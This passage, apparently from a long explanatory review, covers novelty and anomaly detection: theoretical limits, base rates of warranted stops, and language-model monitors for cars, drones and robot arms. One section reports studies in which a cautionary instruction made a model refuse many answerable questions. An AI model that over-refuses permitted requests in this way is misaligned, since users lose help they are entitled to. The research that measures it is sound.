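and a density model of the known data supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues give an example in which known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, novel inputs follow one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the known inputs gives low scores to values far from 0 on either side, for an AUROC of about 0.86. A very wrong model, with its mean far to the left, gives lower scores the further right a value lies. Its AUROC approaches 0.92, because the novel inputs happen to be on the right.

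### Every score misses something

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no detector beats chance on every possible kind of novelty. A score reduces each input to one number, so many different inputs can share the same score. Someone who knows the scoring function can therefore construct novel inputs whose scores have exactly the same distribution as those of known inputs, which makes the AUROC ½. This holds even if the detector's designer knows the distribution of known inputs perfectly. The proof assumes only that the score does not almost always identify the exact input.

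In their example, known inputs form a round cloud of points on a plane, and each point's score is the density of the cloud there, which depends only on distance from the centre. If every point is moved onto a single diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre, the distribution of scores stays the same. A score based on distance from the diagonal would separate the original points from the moved ones perfectly, but it would miss other novelties.

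The proof applies to one score at a time, so it doesn't show that any particular novelty is undetectable, and the novelties it constructs may never occur in practice. A bird classifier needs to detect unlisted birds and perhaps squirrels, not every image that could be constructed to fool it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers need to specify which novelties a detector is for.

They are more hopeful than Li and colleagues about density models. If known and novel inputs never coincide, a perfect model gives every novel input a density of zero and detects all of them. On this view, when a model trained on images of animals and vehicles assigns higher probability to images of house numbers, it has estimated the probabilities badly.

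Even a tiny error in a model's probabilities can make novel images look more familiar than known ones. Suppose a model should spread its probability evenly over a million known images, but moves 1% of it to 10,000 novel ones, also evenly. Each known image then has a probability of 0.99 in a million and each novel image 1 in a million, so the model ranks every novel image as more familiar than every known one. Yet 99% of the images it generates would still be known ones, and its average log-probability on known images would fall only from −13.82 to −13.83. The usual ways of checking a generative model could easily miss the error.

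### When can detection work without labels?

Yang and colleagues' theorem concerns missing information rather than dilution. They conclude that no single method for training networks without labels can work for every possible set of classes, because any training task that compresses its input leaves out some distinction.

One test for this randomly splits the classes within a single collection, with three quarters known and a quarter novel, so that known and novel images can differ only in class. On faces, cars and food, two approaches that don't use labels scored between 0.461 and 0.553, close to guessing. One trained a network to predict how an image had been rotated, and the other used a diffusion model to fill in hidden parts of an image.

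SimCLR, which learns by matching altered copies of a picture, did better when the classes looked less alike.

| Collection split into known and novel classes | SimCLR, no labels | Classifier trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.644 | 0.788 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.702 | 0.783 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.776 | 0.853 |

SimCLR scored 0.998 when food images were known and CIFAR-10 images were novel. A benchmark that takes its novel images from a different dataset could therefore miss the failure completely.

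These results are consistent with the success of label-free detectors on DINOv3. The theorem applies only when the training task is independent of the classes, but DINOv3's training evidently produces features related to object category. Barkley and colleagues also mostly tested whether detectors could spot a new kind of object or a picture from a different collection. None of their tests required detecting an unfamiliar expression on a familiar face.

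Results from an older self-supervised network show that detection can also fail when the features contain the relevant information. Reiss and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained with DINO and treated one facial expression at a time as known. The nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of only 0.600, although a linear classifier trained with labelled anomalies reached 0.892 on the same features. The features retained a good deal of information about expression, but a detector without labels could not identify it as relevant.

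### Why have larger models done better so far?

Larger models have generally done better on standard tests of near-distribution novelty detection, including when Barkley and colleagues compared three sizes of DINOv3. This suggests that irrelevant features don't always accumulate faster than useful ones as models grow.

Li and colleagues also found improvement. With the maximum logit, a ResNet-50 wrongly accepted 80% of images from novel ImageNet categories, while DINOv2 ViT-G, a far larger model, accepted 45%. They acknowledge that pretraining on many classes generally helps, but object that progress on hard novelties is slow and that a large gap remains between the best detector and the oracle. Selecting the features using the novel images closed much of this gap, so irrelevant features were still a problem at that scale.

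The simple model of Reiss and colleagues makes enrichment look worse than it is, because every added feature is useless. Suppose instead that a novelty shifts m of the k features by 3 standard deviations. The approximation becomes

AUROC ≈ Φ(9m / √(4k + 36m))

With 100 features, one of them informative, the AUROC is 0.67. With 1,000 features, three informative ones keep it at about 0.66, and ten raise it to 0.91. To keep the AUROC steady, the number of informative features has to grow only about as fast as the square root of the total. Pretraining on thousands of categories could easily add informative features that fast for an unlisted animal, while adding very little that helps with an unusual camera angle.

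Barkley and colleagues observed something like this when CIFAR-10 was known and CIFAR-100 was novel. As DINOv3 models got larger, the known images became more spread out by Mahalanobis distance, which on its own would make novel images harder to detect. But the novel images moved outward even more, so detection improved.

The number of features is also a crude measure of richness. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, a revised version of their earlier work, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) looked for properties of the known images that predict how well Mahalanobis distance detects novelty. The best predictor they report is the number of directions in which similar images differ from one another, multiplied by how steeply the variation within a class falls from its largest direction to its smallest. A lower product went with better detection, so more local directions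 need not hurt if the variation within classes is spread more evenly.

Janiak and colleagues used this product to choose how strongly to rescale the lengths of the feature vectors. Choosing this way needs no novel images, and it usually worked better than leaving the lengths alone or making them all equal. So designers can reduce some unhelpful variation without knowing what kind of novelty to expect. Another example is Barkley and colleagues' ReSCOPED detector, which adds noise to the features. They chose the noise level using only images of house numbers and celebrity faces, and similar levels worked well across 59 combinations of model and task, including language tasks. They suggest that moderate noise blurs unimportant variation but preserves larger differences.

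General adjustments like these can't determine whether a new expression matters more than a new face. So far, the no-free-lunch argument has been accurate when pretraining did not emphasise the important attribute, but it has predicted results on standard benchmarks poorly. Those benchmarks mostly test for new object categories, which ImageNet labels also describe.

### Is guidance a form of understanding?

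There are several ways to specify which differences matter for detection. In the experiment by Reiss and colleagues, labels for known expressions helped a network detect a new one that nobody had shown it or named in advance.

Text can do the same if the model has learned the words in the right sense. Yang and colleagues tested CLIPN, the version of CLIP with a learned "no", on their randomly split collections. Its best AUROC was 0.811 on cars and 0.849 on food, higher than the classifiers trained with labels. On facial expressions it reached only 0.587, compared with 0.708 for the classifier. The captions in CLIPN's training data often named car models, but many images captioned "angry" showed no human face, and one showed a fist. The class names described the right attribute, but the model had not learned to associate them with faces.

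Using examples of novelty to guide training is riskier. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". The network then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In their tests, training a network to be uncertain about a large collection of outside images improved the detection of most new categories. But it lowered accuracy on familiar categories by more than 10% when the photographs came from other collections or had artificial distortions.

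Engineers can also build guidance into the representation. Hoshen describes a detector for security cameras that uses the type of object, its speed and people's posture, on the assumption that incidents will show up in one of these. Another detector inspects sets of parts that should contain two screws, two washers and two nuts. Its designers knew that the mixture of parts mattered but their order didn't, so they used a representation that ignores order.

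In each case somebody understood the task well enough to know which differences call for a different response. The original proposal was meant to let a system do without this kind of practical understanding. But it is much less than knowing how to handle every situation. An engineer can choose speed as a feature without foreseeing a cyclist riding through a shopping centre, and the detector can flag the cyclist without representing why a fast-moving object there is a problem. People can supply this part of the understanding, provided that the system's features already represent the attribute they choose.

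Borrowing works less well when nobody knows in advance which attribute will matter. Hoshen gives the example of scientific discovery, where the next important anomaly may involve a property that nobody thought to measure. As a simpler challenge, he asks which image in ImageNet is the most anomalous. The question has no obvious answer until someone decides which attribute to judge the images by.

Even the right attribute may not be enough to detect novelty. If an engineer restricted a detector to the size of the spots on the X-ray, the two spots would still be close in size, and someone would also have to supply the 3 mm boundary.

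## Is detection good enough to tell a system when to stop?

To use a detection score, somebody has to choose the threshold below which the system stops. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are novel. Its threshold accepts 95% of known inputs and 30% of novel ones. This is an FPR95 of 30%, close to the best result that Bitterwolf and colleagues found on NINCO. The system stops for 70 of the novel inputs and misses 30. It also stops for 5% of the 9,900 known inputs, or 495, so only 12% of its 565 stops are for novel inputs.

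That share depends heavily on how common novelty is. If π is the proportion of novel inputs, m the miss rate and a the false-alarm rate, then

share of stops that are warranted = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)a]

| Novel inputs per 10,000 | Missed | Stops | Warranted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 1,150 | 61% |
| 100 | 30 | 565 | 12% |
| 10 | 3 | about 507 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 0.3 | about 501 | 0.14% |

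Every row uses the same detector, with the same AUROC and FPR95. Catching more novel inputs would do little to reduce needless stops. Even if the detector caught every one of 100 novel inputs, only 17% of its stops would be warranted.

A stricter test for novelty would reduce false alarms but miss more novelties. If the scores of known and novel inputs each follow a normal curve with the same spread, making half of the stops in the second row warranted would require tightening the threshold until the system caught only about 27 of the 100 novelties.

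Whether 12% is acceptable depends on how much harm a needless stop does compared with a missed novelty. In that row, the system makes 495 needless stops to catch 70 novelties, so the detector is worth having if missing a novelty does more harm than about seven needless stops. With ten novel inputs, that threshold rises to about 71 stops. A doctor might gladly take a second look at seven ordinary X-rays to catch one strange one, but seven needless emergency stops on a motorway are harder to justify.

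### Choosing a threshold without examples

The engineers can measure the 5% in this example because they have plenty of known inputs, but they can't measure the 30% in advance because it depends on how novel inputs will score. If they had a representative sample of novel inputs, they could simply train the system to handle them.

In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) therefore set a robot's threshold using only ordinary experience. They store observations from times when the robot performed well and score each one by its similarity to the other stored observations. They then set the threshold so that 95% of the stored observations pass.

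Even the 5% false-alarm rate holds only while ordinary inputs stay the same. In one test with a simulated car, a detector using CLIP's image features raised false alarms on 5% of ordinary scenes, but on 57% when the stored observations came from other routes. The new roads looked different, although nothing on them was dangerous.

Tuning the threshold on a few sample novelties helps only if later novelties score similarly. In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues compared the contents of simulated driving scenes with those of stored ordinary scenes. Objects that don't belong on a road, such as robots, scored as clearly unusual, but stop signs on billboards scored close to ordinary scenes. The best threshold differed between kinds of anomaly.

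A system that monitors video can also raise many false alarms because it checks so often. At two observations per second, a 5% false-alarm rate means 360 false alarms an hour, though many would come in clusters because successive frames look alike. Filtering the output over time can help a lot. *LSRE* (2025), which presents a hazard detector for driving, reports that filtering reduced false alarms from 8.29% to 0.98% of frames in 30 minutes of ordinary simulated driving.

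Such filtering usually causes delay, because the system has to wait for more evidence. Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, studied this trade-off in networks of rain gauges. Dust and debris can block a gauge, which then records no rain. Combining several days of readings saves technicians from needless visits, but the network goes without good data in the meantime. A delay of days is tolerable in a rainfall network but not in a moving car.

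### Familiar objects in unfamiliar situations

Blocked gauges are also hard to detect because zero is the most common correct reading. A zero is suspicious only when it has rained at nearby stations.

Objects on a road can mislead in the same way. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha et al., 2023) describes a Tesla behind a truck carrying switched-off traffic lights. The car displayed a stream of traffic lights passing through it. Other Teslas have braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. The paper calls these cases semantic anomalies, meaning unusual combinations of individually ordinary things.

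A detector built on known classes has nothing to flag in the traffic lights on the truck. "Traffic light" is on the list of classes and the objects are traffic lights, so a good classifier gives them a high maximum logit and a good detector accepts them. A more accurate classifier would probably accept them with more confidence. A network with finer features could have distinguished the viceroy as another species, but these traffic lights don't belong to another class.

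*Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) defines a scene as anomalous if it contains two objects o_i and o_j whose relation R(o_i, o_j) is not in C, the set of relations that the context allows. With 50 kinds of object and ten relations, such as "next to" and "carried by", there are 25,000 combinations, and whether one is acceptable can depend on what the vehicle is doing, so nobody is likely to write out C by hand. Large language models have learned from text about a vast range of everyday situations, so researchers have tried using them instead of a list.

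### A language model that watches the road

Elhafsi and colleagues built a monitor that judges driving scenes from text descriptions. Twice a second, an object detector turns the camera image into a list of phrases, such as "a traffic light on a truck". A language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, then answers four questions about each item: whether it is common on the road, whether it can influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. Finally, the model labels the whole scene normal or anomalous.

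In a driving simulator, the language-model monitor detected 92% of 50 anomalies but raised false alarms on 22% of ordinary observations. SCOD, which estimates the uncertainty of the car's object detector, detected 30% of the anomalies, and Mahalanobis distance detected 48%. Many of the language model's errors came from bad descriptions. With correct descriptions, it detected every anomaly and its false-alarm rate fell to 8%.

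The 92% is less impressive than it looks because of how Elhafsi and colleagues counted. They scored a detection if the monitor raised at least one alarm while an anomaly was in view, but they counted false alarms separately for each observation. Suppose an anomaly stays in view for ten observations, or five seconds. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 22% of observations would catch it 92% of the time, because 1 − 0.78¹⁰ is about 0.92. This comparison somewhat understates the monitor's performance, because its false-alarm rate was only 12% in the drives that contained anomalies, and random alarms at that rate would catch 72%. The result with correct descriptions is stronger evidence, since the monitor caught 100% of anomalies and random alarms on 8% of observations would catch 57%.

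Ronecker and colleagues later tested GPT-4o, a newer model, on simulated scenes from the same project, counting every frame separately. It flagged 33% of anomalous frames and 3% of ordinary ones. It flagged 62% of the frames with out-of-place objects but only 12% of those with stop signs on billboards. Their best method, which compares the features of separate objects with stored ones, caught 44% of anomalous frames, with a false-alarm rate of 17%. A simpler version tended to flag whatever looked new. In one scene, it flagged a Tesla Cybertruck, which was missing from the stored images, but not the traffic lights on it.

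A language model also can't correct a wrong description that seems plausible. In another test, Elhafsi and colleagues measured how often each monitor flagged mistakes by the car's object detector. The language model flagged 9% of them, with 42% false alarms, while SCOD flagged 80%, with 46% false alarms. A monitor that reasons about a scene therefore doesn't replace one that checks whether the object detector is right.

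A monitor can also detect that something is odd without being able to predict whether a particular machine will fail. Elhafsi and colleagues tested this with a robot arm that had to put coloured blocks into bowls among distracting objects, such as a spatula with a square purple head that resembled a purple block. The language model used as a monitor flagged 86% of the confusing objects and only 16% of the neutral ones, which roughly agrees with human judgment. But among the trials with confusing objects, it had flagged 90% of those in which the arm succeeded and 83% of those in which it failed, so its flags did not help predict when this arm would fail.

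### A slow monitor for a fast controller

Reasoning also takes time. When Sinha and colleagues ran their system on a small drone, GPT-3.5 took an average of 3.1 seconds to reason about a scene and GPT-4 took 18.9. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 260 metres in 18.9 seconds.

Sinha and colleagues divide the work between a fast detector and a slow reasoner:

1. A small language model turns the description of the scene into a vector, which takes about 0.03 seconds. If the vector is unlike every stored observation, the detector raises an alarm.
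2. The drone switches to a flight path from which it can still reach all of its prepared fallbacks, such as an alternative landing site. This usually means slowing down.
3. Meanwhile, a large language model decides whether the drone should carry on or use one of the fallbacks.

In one trial, an unfamiliar keyboard lay on the ground near the landing site. The fast detector raised an alarm, and the large model correctly decided that the drone could land. When a second drone was sitting on the landing site, the large model sent the first drone elsewhere.

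They then simulated 500 flights to test the planning. With their planner, the drone always reached the fallback that the large model had chosen. It succeeded in 23% of flights with a planner that prepared fallbacks but ignored the model's delay, and in 15% with one that began planning only after the danger was clear. The simulation assumed a reply within 1.5 seconds, faster than either model managed on the real drone. They also proved that the drone will reach the chosen fallback in time if the reply arrives within the assumed limit. The proof doesn't cover anomalies that the fast detector misses or bad choices by the large model.

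In simulated driving, one version of the fast detector caught 95% of anomalies with 5% false alarms, but it was given perfect descriptions of the objects. GPT-4V, which reasoned directly from the images, caught 89% with 10% false alarms. The smallest language model, which was quick enough to run on the drone, caught 69%.

The second job, deciding which anomalies matter, needed a much more capable model. For an imaginary air taxi, the large model had to distinguish dangerous anomalies from harmless ones, such as another plane on a known flight path. Llama 2, with seven billion parameters, ordered a fallback in 52% of the dangerous cases and 46% of the harmless ones, which is little better than guessing. GPT-4 ordered a fallback in 65% of the dangerous cases and 6% of the harmless ones when it answered immediately, and in 89% and 10% when it reasoned first.

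A monitor can work without language if its job is narrow enough. *RC-NF* (2026) presents a detector for robot arms that learns how the arm and the objects normally move together during a task and flags a departure from that pattern within 100 milliseconds.

### Monitors from 2025 and 2026

Later monitors mostly use vision-language models, which take images directly. Brusnicki and colleagues asked more than 30 such models whether real traffic photographs were anomalous. They also trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL, to give a one-word answer. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) used video clips that British learner drivers practise on, and gave a model five frames from five seconds of video at a time. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a ship monitor whose alarm starts a safe manoeuvre that continues until a person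 takes control.

Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, judge the vehicle's response instead of the scene. Their model uses the start of a clip to predict whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait, then compares that prediction with a description of what the car did. A car that brakes for a stop sign on a billboard fails the check, and so does one that drives over a fire hose in use.

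| Monitor | Test | Detected | False alarms | Time per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Brusnicki and colleagues) | Real photographs | 77% | about 11% | 28.7 s |
| Trained Qwen2.5-VL (Brusnicki and colleagues) | Real photographs | 91% | about 3% | 0.08 s |
| Runwal and colleagues | Practice videos | 77% | 47% | 0.5 s |
| *Foundation models on the bridge* | Small set with edited images | 100% | about 4% | 1–2 s |
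| Adejumo and colleagues | AI-generated videos | 77% | 12% | 46.9 s |

(The last time comes from a slightly different version of the test.)

The trained Qwen model looks the best of these for a vehicle because it is accurate and fast. But about half of its test photographs were anomalous. If one scene in a thousand were anomalous, only about 3% of the alarms from a monitor with the same error rates would be correct.

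It had also trained on about 4,000 labelled photographs from the same collection, many of them anomalous, so the test shows how well it recognises anomalies similar to those it trained on. Adejumo and colleagues measured how much this can matter. After training, their own model was 93.6% accurate on new clips of familiar scenarios, but only 73.6% accurate on scenarios it hadn't trained on, which was lower than without any training.

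Brusnicki and colleagues improved detection without training by asking Gemini 2.0 Flash to describe the road, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather separately before judging the scene. The share of anomalies it caught rose from 62% to 90%. The process took five queries and about 18 seconds.

Runwal and colleagues' monitor missed its target of catching 90% of hazards, and they conclude that it must not be a vehicle's only safety layer. They also found that overall accuracy can be misleading. Compressing the model's weights to four bits by one common method raised its accuracy on the videos from 60% to 69%, but the share of hazards it caught fell from 77% to 11%. Accuracy rose because the compressed model called almost everything normal, and most of the video was normal.

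### Do models notice when a question doesn't fit the scene?

A monitor has an advantage over a household robot because it is told to look for problems. The robot usually gets an ordinary request and has to notice by itself that something is wrong with the request.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, tested this with video of indoor scenes. They collected 500 questions that people might ask a robot and found that it should decline to answer 32.4% of them. They then wrote 1,636 questions that a robot should decline to answer. Some asked about things outside the video, and others assumed something false, such as what the teddy bear on the bed is made of when there is no teddy bear there.

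The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined to answer 42.8% of these questions, and people declined 91.2%. For questions with a false assumption, the figures were 39.7% and 94.2%. These are 2025 models, so the gap may have narrowed since.

Telling a model to be careful mostly made it refuse more. With an added instruction, a small Qwen model declined 75.9% of the unanswerable questions instead of 28.6%, but it also refused many answerable ones, and its overall accuracy stayed around 60%. Training raised the rate to 83%, but the model had learned which questions sound unanswerable. The rate stayed the same when Wu and colleagues replaced the pictures with random ones, and a simple classifier that saw only the words did just as well. The trained model also gave the same answer to a question whether or not the scene contained what it asked about.

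*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) reports a similar weakness with spatial questions, some of which are unanswerable because one object hides another. On these questions, no model both declined more than 55% of the unanswerable ones and was right more than 55% of the time when it declined.

### Does noticing take less competence than acting?

These results support the objection for familiar objects in unfamiliar situations. A monitor can't flag the traffic lights on the truck unless it represents their relation to the truck in some form. Correct descriptions of the scene improved detection, and so did describing it piece by piece. Deciding which anomalies were dangerous took a large model with time to reason.

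Still, a system can often recognise a problem without being able to solve it, as with the patch of tar on the road. In the drone experiments, the fast detector only had to detect that the keyboard was new, and the large model only had to choose from a short list of plans. Neither had to fly the drone. A slow model with broad knowledge can therefore supervise a fast controller that lacks it, as long as the problem is detected early enough and the controller can keep the available plans feasible while the slow model decides.

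How much easier it is to notice a novel situation than to work out how to handle it depends on the case. Once a car has recognised that the traffic lights are cargo, it has almost solved the problem, because it should just ignore them. But it can stop for a fire hose across the road without knowing how the firefighters will direct traffic afterwards. It still has to recognise the hose as a reason to stop, which was the harder task for Adejumo and colleagues' monitor. In one version of the test, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions to harmless things but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard.

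The fallback also has to suit the situation. In the driving simulations of Elhafsi and colleagues, every anomaly made the car stop somewhere unsafe, such as in the middle of an intersection or on a freeway. A monitor that responded by stopping the car would have produced the same unsafe stop. Either someone has to decide beforehand what the car should do instead, or the monitor has to represent the situation well enough to choose. The fallback for a medical scan is much simpler because the system can pass the image to a doctor, and a 47-second delay in deciding to do so will rarely matter.
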